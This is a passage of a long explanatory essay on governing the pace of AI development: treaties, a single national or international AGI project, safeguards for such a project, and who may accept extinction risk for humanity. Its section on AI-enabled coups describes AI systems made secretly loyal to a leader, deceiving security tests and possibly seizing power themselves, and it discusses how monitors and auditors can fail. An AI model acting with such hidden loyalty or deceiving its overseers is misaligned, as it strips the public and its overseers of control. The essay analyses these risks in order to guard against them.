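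Scher and colleagues would also start with modest talks and measures that build confidence and transparency, then move to stricter measures as political support grows. They admit that the full treaty lacks that support now. Arms control has usually developed this way, but slowly. The United States and the Soviet Union took nine years of intermittent negotiation to reach the START treaty of 1991, which cut their long-range nuclear weapons. If the computation needed for a given AI ability kept falling threefold a year, it would fall almost 20,000-fold in nine years.

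### What the United Nations panel can do

The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI, but it cannot limit anyone's research. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They summarise the evidence on AI's benefits and risks in an annual report, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. Their mandate excludes military uses. The panel presents its work to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments exchange views. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can inspect a data centre or punish a country.

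The UN's AI panel could still make an agreement easier to enforce by changing what governments believe about the risk. A government would be easier to deter from cheating if it came to believe that its own project added five percentage points to the risk of extinction, rather than one. But the panel would have to persuade governments that have their own experts and secret information, and the United States opposed the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026. The Montreal Protocol also has scientific panels, and its member countries can respond to their findings by voting for tighter limits. The AI panel has no treaty to report to, so for limits to be binding, governments would have to negotiate a treaty or the Security Council would have to impose them. The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution.

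## One joint project instead of many competing ones

A treaty or a national law can limit what AI developers do, but the developers still compete within the limits. Governments could instead replace the developers with a single project that builds the most advanced AI, and ban everyone else from building it. The ban matters as much as the project because without it, the project would be one more competitor, and in most models of an AI race an extra competitor makes disaster more likely.

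### Three designs and what became of them

The national design copies the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the first prominent case for it in June 2024. He wanted the United States to build a healthy lead, use part of that lead for safety work, and use its strength to set up an international safety regime, according to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Later in 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as the most competent people.

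Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. One difference is that there was no commercial atomic bomb industry in 1942, whereas a government that wanted a single AI project today would have to take over an existing industry.

The Trump administration likens the urgency and ambition of its Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, to those of the Manhattan Project, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026). But it has not organized AI development as a single project. The mission pays for the use of AI in science. In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose 278 projects in fields such as nuclear energy and new materials, and universities lead 168 of them. The federal commitment of just over $5 billion is about 1% of what Anthropic alone has promised to pay for chips and servers. On its website, *America's Super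 Intelligence Initiatives*, the administration says the country is in a race it intends to win, but it leaves development to companies. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in November 2026 that development "will continue to be powered by American innovators", according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, describes a project of allied democracies in detail. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to the supply of chips: Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Members would need the project's approval for any training run outside it above 10^27 operations, and the project would hire one or more companies to do its own work. China could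 join, but not as a founder. Countries that stayed out but stopped training frontier models would still get a share of the profits and access to some models, while those that kept training them would lose all AI-related trade.

The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* recounts how Intelsat later faced competition from national satellites, then from regional ones and fibre-optic cables, before it was privatised in 2001. Intelsat shows that countries can share a strategic technology, but an AGI project that lost its monopoly in the same way would also lose much of its power to slow research down. In *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought says it no longer plans to pursue the idea.

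CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for a project open to every country. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed the strictest version, a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Under the plan in *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), MAGIC would be the world's only AGI project. Everyone else would have to stay below 10^24 operations, the same limit as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. MAGIC could build more powerful systems once its researchers and world leaders had strong evidence that it could do so safely. Unlike CERN, which publishes its results, MAGIC would work in closed facilities on an isolated network.

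The governments at the summit acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm, but they neither capped computation nor founded a laboratory. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used the phrase "CERN for AI" for a different kind of plan, which would finance large computing centres where more European companies and scientists could train advanced models. MAGIC, by contrast, would leave only one developer.

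### Fewer racers, better security and one place to stop

The first argument for a single project is that its members would no longer have to fear or race one another. It would also reduce the risk that one overly optimistic developer makes a mistake that affects everyone. If each developer has a 10% error rate, as in the earlier example, merging five into one would cut the chance of a harmful step from 41% to 10%, or to 19% if China had its own project.

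Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives several reasons why the gain from a joint project could be smaller. Teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies without merging them. Companies also push one another towards safety by examining rivals' systems and publishing safety research to look more responsible.

The second argument concerns theft. A merger gives thieves fewer places to steal from, and a government project could use the defences of the intelligence agencies. But it would also be a more tempting target. Suppose that spies have a 20% chance of stealing the best model from each of three companies, which gives them a 49% chance of getting at least one. A merger makes theft less likely if their chance against the single project, even with extra effort, is below 49%. Forethought expects a merger to work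 better against weaker thieves than against China, which is skilled and would have even more reason to try. The Manhattan Project guarded its secrets closely, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs and others passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union.

The third argument is that a single project could stop quickly. Miotti wants regulators to watch for danger, raise an alarm, and use a "kill switch" to halt training or withdraw a model. They would hold drills to time each step. Five companies would need five such systems and would have to trust one another to use them. Somebody would still have to decide to stop, and Forethought warns that a government that founded the project to beat China might find a pause politically harder, even with a larger lead.

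A merger could well produce a larger lead, because it pools computation. If four companies of equal size combined their computation, the project would have four times as much as each had before, or two doublings. ChinaTalk's figures imply that each doubling adds three and a quarter months, so the project's lead over China would grow by about six and a half months. But if China merged its companies too, it might gain as much, in which case the lead would be no larger and both countries would reach dangerous systems sooner. Bureaucracy might cancel the gain in speed, which would suit people who want slower research, as long as no rival overtook the project.

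### How lowering one risk can raise another

Rendall and colleagues distinguish three risks in a race to superintelligence. A country may lose the race to its rival, the race may start a war, or humanity may lose control of AI. A national project is mainly meant to reduce the first risk, and it can increase the other two.

Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan relies on several things going right. China would have to refrain from attacking before the United States succeeded. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its safety regime, or overthrow its government without unbearable losses. American leaders would also have to care enough about safety to use their lead to pursue it, and Rendall and colleagues see little such concern in the Trump administration.

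They also give reasons to doubt that China would attack. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But a government that could see its rival's AI going through an intelligence explosion might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Officials' disbelief in superintelligence makes war less likely, but it also makes them careless about losing control of their own systems. Warnings that superintelligence is near could make them more careful with those systems, but also more afraid of their rival. A national project that openly seeks a decisive advantage would increase that fear. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is currently racing to superintelligence, so such a project might start a race.

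Applied to several choices, and compared with the present competition between companies, their three risks would probably change as follows:

| Choice | Losing to a rival | War | Losing control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| National project at full speed | Less likely, unless the rival speeds up too | More likely | More likely |
| National project that spends its lead on safety | Little change once it has spent the lead | More likely | Less likely |
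| One country slows down alone | More likely | Little change | Less likely, unless a rival builds the system |
| Joint American and Chinese project | Less likely while both stay | Less likely while both stay | Less likely |
| Sharing safety research | Little change | Little change | Less likely |

The joint project works best if it lasts. If it broke up, each country would leave knowing the other's methods as well as its own, and the race would resume at a more dangerous stage. Rendall and colleagues add that an international monopoly would face some of the obstacles that defeated the Baruch Plan for atomic energy.

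They are more hopeful about shared safety research, since no country gains when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. AI is a harder case because safety research can also make models more capable.

### No competitor to expose mistakes

If a company hides a fault in its model today, its rivals have the skill to find it and a reason to publicize it. With a single project, nearly everyone with that skill would work for it. Embedded evaluators could replace some of the lost criticism, as when METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's monitoring, but they would need somewhere outside the project to learn how frontier systems work. If every important AI system in a country came from the same project, the systems might also all share the same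 fault.

Customers would also lose from a single project, because competing companies try to sell better models sooner and at lower prices. Forethought expects a single project to give the public less access to advanced AI. Releasing models more slowly protects people from misuse, but it also widens the gap in ability between the project and everyone else.

### AI that replaces the people who can refuse

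Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), advanced AI removes this limit in roughly four steps:

1. AI systems and robots become able to do the work of soldiers, officials and AI researchers.
2. Leaders replace people with them, perhaps for ordinary reasons such as efficiency or military competition.
3. The systems obey one person or a small group, even when people in the same jobs would have refused.
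4. That group seizes power. Strikes and civil disobedience have little effect, because the new rulers no longer need the people who take part.

The obedience in the third step could be open or secret. It could be open if an army trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority. The robots may then carry out an illegal order from the head of state. Secret loyalty could begin in an AI project whose leader has replaced most of the researchers with AI. The leader could order these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation would do the same to the next, until the army buys one. A small group could also gain exclusive access to AI that excels at hacking, strategy or weapons design, and use it to take over without the army's help.

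The fictional example of Project Prometheus combines all of these dangers. In 2030, the US government merges frontier AI development into one project, and its director secretly makes every new system loyal to himself. Security tests find nothing, because no outside organisation has AI good enough to detect the deception. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director's robots surround the White House.

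Safety research would not necessarily prevent such a coup. A leader who wants to seize power needs AI that reliably does what he intends, so progress on alignment could help him. If alignment fails without anyone noticing, the coup may succeed at first, until the AI takes power for itself.

Forethought stresses that all this requires AI far more capable than today's, and that competition doesn't remove the danger. A company's chief executive or a head of state could try the same thing even if several projects existed. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers, but this helps only if the other systems can stop any that are secretly loyal to someone. Suppose each of three suppliers has an independent 5% chance of delivering secretly loyal systems. If a coup needs systems from two suppliers, both loyal to the same person, the danger is below 1%. But coups have succeeded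 with just a few battalions when other forces did not intervene, and if one supplier's systems were enough, buying from three would raise the danger from 5% to 14%.

### Forethought's verdict

Forethought concluded in a 2024 analysis that a single Western project was probably bad overall, because it would concentrate too much power. It called this judgement very uncertain and listed ways it could be wrong. Separate companies might be impossible to secure, regulation might fail to restrain them, or China might not speed up in response to a single project.

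Whether a single project is worthwhile also depends on how likely extinction is. The researchers put the probability of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many others do. If a single project would lower extinction risk by two percentage points and raise the risk of a permanent dictatorship by five, it is worthwhile only if the dictatorship is less than 40% as bad as extinction. Someone who thinks extinction much more likely might expect the project to lower that risk by ten points, and should then accept it even if dictatorship is just as bad.

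Forethought argues that rising costs push towards fewer developers but not necessarily one, in reply to people who think the question is pointless because only one developer will be left anyway. If revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, two developers can split the market and both cover their costs. A government can also stay closely involved through contracts, as it does in defence.

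Forethought's 2026 proposal is more favourable, and tentatively calls an international project the most desirable feasible option. Such a project would be less likely to lead to a dictatorship than a purely American government project, because allied countries could restrain the US government. It is less clear whether it would be better than well-regulated private companies, since its main drawbacks would still be bureaucracy and concentrated power.

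Some designs fall between one project and many. A central project could do only the pretraining and safety testing, then share models slightly behind its best with companies that would refine and sell them. Or it could have a monopoly only on AI that can do AI research, leaving companies free to develop other abilities. Forethought isn't sure that developers can separate the ability to do AI research from other abilities in practice.

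### Which safeguards a controller could remove

A project's founders can write checks and balances into its rules, but whoever controls the data centres may later ignore them. Under the Intelsat plan, the United States has 52% of the votes, enough to make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The rule about votes could turn out to be weak, because companies may buy up to 23% of the shares but cannot vote. If they bought all 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, just over two-thirds. The rule about founders is therefore the main check, since the United States would still need five of the other eight to agree.

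The project would encrypt each model and divide the key among the nine founders, so that nobody could decrypt it unless six of them agreed. This would restrain even a government that had stopped respecting the rules. However, a model has to be decrypted on the chips to run, so the divided key protects a stored model better than one in use. A government that seized the chips and kept the staff could also train a new model.

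The leaders of all nine countries would also have access to kill switches. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, where soldiers could occupy them and disconnect a foreign switch. The switches would be harder to defeat if the chips stopped automatically whenever they didn't receive permission from the countries. But if any country could stop the project alone, and each had a 10% chance of doing so wrongly, harmless work would be interrupted in 61% of cases. That may be acceptable for a stop of a few days, but not for a permanent one.

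A project's leader may refuse to give outside auditors the access they need. Forethought counts government oversight among the safeguards that a leader cannot remove alone. A company's chief executive cannot remove it, but in a national project the head of state might control both the project and the officials who oversee it. Auditors who answer to the legislature, or to another country, would be harder to dismiss.

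| Safeguard | Does it need the controllers' continuing consent? | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Voting rules | Yes | The host country ignores a vote |
| Outside audit | Yes, unless someone else can force access | The auditors' own AI is too weak to find the deception |
| Divided keys | No, for stored models | The host seizes a running model or trains another |
| Foreign kill switches | No, while they stay connected | The host cuts the connection |
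| Allies' control of chip supplies | No | Existing chips keep working |
| Competing developers | No | The government merges or bans them |

Two of the safeguards, competing developers and the allies' control of chip supplies, already exist, but those who control the project must agree to the others at the start. Forethought argues that even powerful leaders have good reason to agree while none of them knows who would end up in control. The chip-making countries also have leverage, because they could refuse to supply an American project that gave them no say. That threat is much weaker once the project has the chips and a large lead.

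## Who may accept a risk of extinction on behalf of everyone

Knowing whether a company, a country or the whole species would best choose the pace of AI research doesn't settle which of them is entitled to choose it. A single careful project might choose better than anyone else could and still have no right to do so. Even the best surgeon needs the patient's permission to operate, though she knows far more about the operation than he does. A company's engineers likewise understand their models better than any parliament does, but nobody outside the company has authorised them to risk other people's lives.

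Altman seems to accept part of this. According to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, he wrote on 30 November 2026 that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI may become. He didn't explain how it would decide. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* objected in 2023 that a handful of chief executives had already decided, on behalf of everyone else, that human-level AI should exist at all.

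### A say for everyone affected

A maxim of Roman law held that everyone should approve what touches everyone. Political theorists now defend a version of it as the all-affected principle, under which people should have a say in the decisions that affect them. Warren (2017) explains in *The All Affected Interests Principle* that people without a say are likely to be subject to forces they can hardly control. Democracies usually give the vote to the citizens of a territory instead. Fung and Gray point out that this leaves outsiders with no democratic way to protect their interests, however deeply a decision affects them.

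Extinction risk fits the principle unusually well, because it affects every living person and each would lose the same thing, the rest of their life. If votes were divided according to stakes, Americans would have about 4% of them, and the employees of a 10,000-person company would have about one vote in 800,000. On this principle, no company or country may accept the risk for everyone. Even a vote of all living people would leave out future generations, whom someone else would have to represent.

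A rival principle gives a say only to the people a decision binds. An American law on AI research binds American companies, so Americans could decide on it alone. But a Kenyan killed by an American AI system would have had no say in that law, because it never bound him. According to *Who Should Decide*, several scholars think that even this narrower principle would extend voting rights far beyond national borders.

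The all-affected principle may apply too widely, because almost every large policy affects foreigners. When the American central bank raises interest rates, for example, borrowers in Brazil may pay more. Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), concluded that the principle would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. A defender can limit it to grave harms that nobody can reverse, which would include extinction but not a rise in interest rates. However, even under the limited version, the countries with nuclear weapons have acted wrongly, because they have exposed the rest of the world to great danger for decades without asking. Someone who thinks those countries were entitled to do so needs another reason to object when a government does the same with AI.

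Frederick Whelan, quoted in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, raised the more basic problem that a group can't decide by vote who belongs to it, because it would first have to know who may vote. This problem makes it hard to found a world electorate democratically, but every existing democracy faced it too.

Giving everyone a say also can't mean giving everyone a veto. If each of 8.2 billion people had only an independent one-in-a-billion chance of objecting, the chance of at least one objection would still be 99.97%. No pace of AI research has everyone's consent, because delay also imposes deaths on people who never agreed to it, such as patients who die the year before a cure arrives.

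These deaths differ from an extinction in two ways. The regulator did not cause the disease that kills the patient, although a regulator who blocks a cure is more than a bystander. People can also end a delay once they think it is doing too much harm, whereas an extinction is permanent. Both differences make a delay easier to justify to people who didn't agree to it, but a delay can still be too long.

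### Justifying a risk to each person

Nobody can ask everyone whether they accept a risk, so some philosophers consider whether it could be justified to each person. This approach is called contractualism, and its best-known version comes from T. M. Scanlon. In his version, an act is wrong, roughly, if people could reasonably reject any set of rules that allowed it. Contractualists compare one person's complaint with another's instead of adding up gains and losses across a population.

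Contractualists disagree about when to compare people's gains and losses. Suppose that a vaccine would spare each of a million children a month's illness but would kill one of them, and nobody can tell which. Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), defends comparing each person's prospects beforehand. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 80 years shortens a child's expected life by about 42 minutes, which is a small loss compared with a month's illness. Other contractualists compare what will actually happen to each person. One child will lose 80 years of life, whereas without the vaccine each child would be ill for only a month.

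Each view is hard to accept in other cases. If the certainty that someone will die outweighs any number of smaller benefits, it is hard to see how air travel could be permissible, since plane crashes occasionally kill people on the ground. But if only each person's prospects count, researchers could apparently use a lottery to choose the subject of a fatal experiment, provided that everyone's chance of benefiting was worth more than their chance of losing.

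If each of 8.2 billion people faced a separate 1% risk of death, about 82 million would almost certainly die. A 1% risk of extinction gives each person the same chance of death, but it means a 1% chance that everyone dies and a 99% chance that nobody does, so it has no certain victims. Delaying AI may well have certain victims, if there are patients whom AI would have cured in time. Taken literally, the view that rejects the vaccine could therefore permit a 1% risk of extinction to save a single patient.

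Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion. Contractualists can avoid it by weighting each complaint by how likely the outcome is. But when everyone shares the same fate, each person's weighted complaint is the same as the one they would have had beforehand, so the two views agree about the risk of extinction.

The remaining question is whether each person's own expected gain justifies the risk. Suppose a 20-year-old has 60 years left and an 80-year-old has eight. A 1% risk of extinction shortens the young person's expected life by about seven months and the old person's by about one. Suppose also that AI would give each of them six more months if all goes well, but only if nobody delays it. Going ahead would then leave the young person about a month worse off, whereas a delay would leave the old person about five months worse off, so the old person has the stronger complaint. If there were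 a thousand young people for every old one, a contractualist who never adds complaints together would still go ahead, but someone who counted total years of life would wait.

Contractualism also fails to account for some of what makes extinction bad. A 1% risk to everyone gives me no stronger complaint than a 1% risk to me alone, and people who will never be born have no complaint at all. Compensation makes many ordinary risks easier to accept. An airline can pay the family of someone its plane killed on the ground, but after an extinction there would be nobody left to pay. AI companies could pay everyone in advance, perhaps with a share of their profits. That would improve the bargain, but the companies would still need people's permission, just as a surgeon needs a patient's permission even when the odds are good.

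### The calculation at Los Alamos

Physicists first faced a decision of this kind in 1942, when Edward Teller told a small group at Berkeley that the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing enough energy to set off more fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, went to warn his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe did the calculations and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", as he told John Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

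Emil Konopinski and others later made a more careful calculation. They found that air hot enough for fusion would radiate energy away faster than fusion could replace it, however hot it got. Where they were unsure of a number, they chose the value that made a runaway reaction more likely.

It is unclear what risk the project would have accepted. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped work if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that limit amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton also told Buck that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. But Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* questions how much of the interview took place, since many of the quotations repeat Compton's memoir almost word for word.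 Bethe said there had never been a probability to weigh, because ignition was impossible. If Buck was right, one physicist set the limit for the whole species, but if Bethe was right, nobody set one, because the people who knew of the question thought they had ruled ignition out.

Only people inside the secret project could object before the first test in July 1945. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up their calculation in a 1946 report, which remained classified until 1973. They recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Also in 1946, Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, warned that an underwater test might ignite the sea. His letter reached General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, but it isn't clear that it changed anything.

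The physicists were right about the atmosphere, but even a careful calculation can leave something out. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. Suppose that one safety calculation in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and that such a mistake means a 1% chance of disaster. Even a calculation that finds no risk then leaves a one in 100,000 chance of disaster, more than three times Compton's supposed limit. Outsiders might have found such a mistake, but nobody was allowed to show them the work.

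### How CERN reviewed its own collider

When CERN started the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, critics feared that it might create microscopic black holes that would swallow the Earth. CERN belonged to 20 European countries, so the decision to start the collider was international, but most of humanity had no part in it.

Physicists changed their reasons for thinking that a collider could not make a black hole that would destroy the Earth. In 1999 they argued that colliders were far too weak to make black holes, but new theories soon suggested that CERN's collider might make them. A CERN study in 2003 then relied on the prediction that such black holes would evaporate at once. After another physicist questioned that prediction, CERN commissioned a further review. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes these changes and argues that courts should be able to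 examine such decisions. Changing an argument in response to new theories isn't necessarily a fault, but each earlier assurance had sounded as final as the one that replaced it.

*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) relied mainly on evidence from cosmic rays, particles from space that have struck the Earth for billions of years with more energy than the Large Hadron Collider produces. If such collisions were dangerous, the Earth and the Sun would no longer exist. However, a black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly through the Earth, while one made in a collider could be slow enough to stay. The physicists therefore also considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. These stars have survived too, so the review found no danger.

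This is much better evidence than anyone had at Los Alamos, and its strength doesn't depend on who presented it. The procedure was weaker. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) says that CERN's management set up the group of five and never claimed it was independent. It also says that all five came from CERN's theory division, although the title page of the group's report gives one of them a different affiliation.

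In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent also objected to letting scientists chosen by a laboratory decide case by case how much risk is acceptable. Physicists can estimate a probability, but they can't use physics to work out how many lives an experiment is worth. With today's population, a one-in-50-million chance of destroying the Earth means 164 expected deaths. A risk that small sounds negligible, but no laboratory would get permission for an experiment that it expected to kill 164 people.

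The public could object because CERN published its reasoning. But critics could not appeal to anyone who would weigh their arguments and could stop the collider. An American court dismissed one lawsuit in 2008 without deciding whether the collider was safe, and CERN, as an international organisation, is largely immune from national courts.

*Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) discusses two remedies. In 2000 the physicist Francesco Calogero suggested that an American laboratory with a collider similar to CERN's should hire a "red team" to try to prove its experiments dangerous. Richard Posner, a judge, wanted a federal board that could forbid research posing an undue risk to human survival. An AI company could hire a red team now. Posner's board would give objectors a body to appeal to, but as an American body it could not have stopped CERN.

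In both cases, the scientists in charge thought the danger was practically zero. Some leaders of AI companies do not think that about AI. The chief executive of Google has called the underlying risk "actually pretty high", but expects humanity to rally as it grows, according to *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025). The same page describes policymakers who expect the technical experts to solve the problem. Nobody at CERN proposed to run a machine with a 1% chance of destroying the Earth and rely on governments to deal with the danger, so CERN's example gives little support to an AI company that approves its own research.

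### Who could speak for humanity

Human rights law gives governments a duty to protect people from extinction risk, but no clear mandate to accept that risk on their behalf. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives an international obligation to regulate AI from the right to life, which forbids states from taking life arbitrarily. A government's duty to protect its own people from a danger does not entitle it to accept that danger for people in other countries.

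The UN General Assembly comes closest to including everyone. Each of its 193 members has one vote, so Tuvalu's 10,000 or so people count as much as India's 1.4 billion. Two-thirds of the members, who may represent as little as 8% of the world's population, can pass its most important resolutions. Its resolutions are also rarely binding.

Most people live under governments that political scientists classify as autocracies, and a delegate from such a government may represent only the regime. Excluding these governments from the decision would leave their people without a representative and would leave out China, whose cooperation may be needed for a slowdown. Elected governments have a better claim to represent their own citizens, but people in other countries did not vote for them.

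A treaty binds only the states that join it, and the strongest states usually write the terms. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, would give a veto only to the United States and China, which together have about a fifth of the world's people. An agreement between them might reduce the danger more than any vote in the UN General Assembly, but its authority over everyone else would rest mainly on the two countries' power.

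A citizens' assembly bypasses governments by choosing ordinary people at random and giving them time to hear evidence. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and voters agreed in a referendum the following year. In 2021 an assembly of about 100 people from around the world discussed climate change. A randomly chosen assembly of that size on AI would have about four Americans and 17 members each from China and India. It could misjudge a close question. If 55% of humanity wanted a pause, a majority of the assembly would oppose it about 13% of the time. The organisers would influence the result by choosing which experts to invite, and members from some countries might be afraid to contradict their governments.

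Future generations could have delegates too. Arrhenius mentions such proxies in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* but doesn't examine them. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and let the post lapse after one term. Wales has had one since 2016, who can advise public bodies but not overrule them. Future people can't instruct or dismiss their delegates. Even honest delegates could disagree about whether a long delay in AI research would help future people.

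All of these bodies have serious defects, but each would include far more of the people at risk than a company's board does. A government or company that wanted better authority for its choice could consult several of them, since their defects differ.

### What people want, according to polls

Recent polls show that most Americans want AI to develop more slowly or more carefully, though the size of the majority depends on the question. The Axios Harris poll in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) made people choose between getting AI right, even if progress is slower, and advancing rapidly despite mistakes, and few people would choose mistakes. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* offered a choice between careful development and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against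 superintelligence, asked about waiting for proof of safety; the results are in a comment under plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). The most neutral question, from the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, was whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

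| Poll | Respondents | Slower or more careful | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris, May 2025 | US public | 77% | 23% |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | US adults | 64% want no superhuman AI until it is proven safe | 5% support fast, unregulated development |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | About 80% | About 20% |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | US adults | 64% say "too fast" | 8% say "too slow" |

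In the AP-NORC poll, 27% of adults thought AI was developing at about the right speed. About three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans said it was developing too fast. Roughly eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. So some people who want a slower pace may be worried about their jobs rather than extinction.

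CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), for which YouGov interviewed 2,051 American adults in September, found a similar wish to slow down. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States must develop it faster than China. The United States can slow down and still develop AI faster than China only if China slows down too, so these answers fit an international agreement better than a slowdown by one country.

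Americans agree much less about who should decide. Fox News found that 28% of voters wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. None of those answers is an international body. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked whether companies, national governments, or international treaties and organisations should manage most of the risks, and both AI experts and American voters preferred the international option. In CBS's poll, people wanted companies and the government to share the responsibility. Pollsters can thus get quite different answers by changing the options they offer.

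These polls also cover only the United States. They are good evidence that most Americans have not agreed to the present pace, but they can't show what the other 96% of humanity would accept.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in." The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also lists Prince Harry, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and the former national security adviser Susan Rice as signatories. Transformer's publisher receives money from the institute.

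The two conditions cover both questions that any decision on pace raises. Scientists would judge whether the technology was safe enough, and the public would decide whether to accept the remaining risk. But the text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, doesn't define the public or say how much support is enough. Requiring a majority in every country would let any one country keep the ban in place. Requiring a majority of humanity would give China and India over a third of the votes, and China's government would have a great deal of control over how its citizens could vote.
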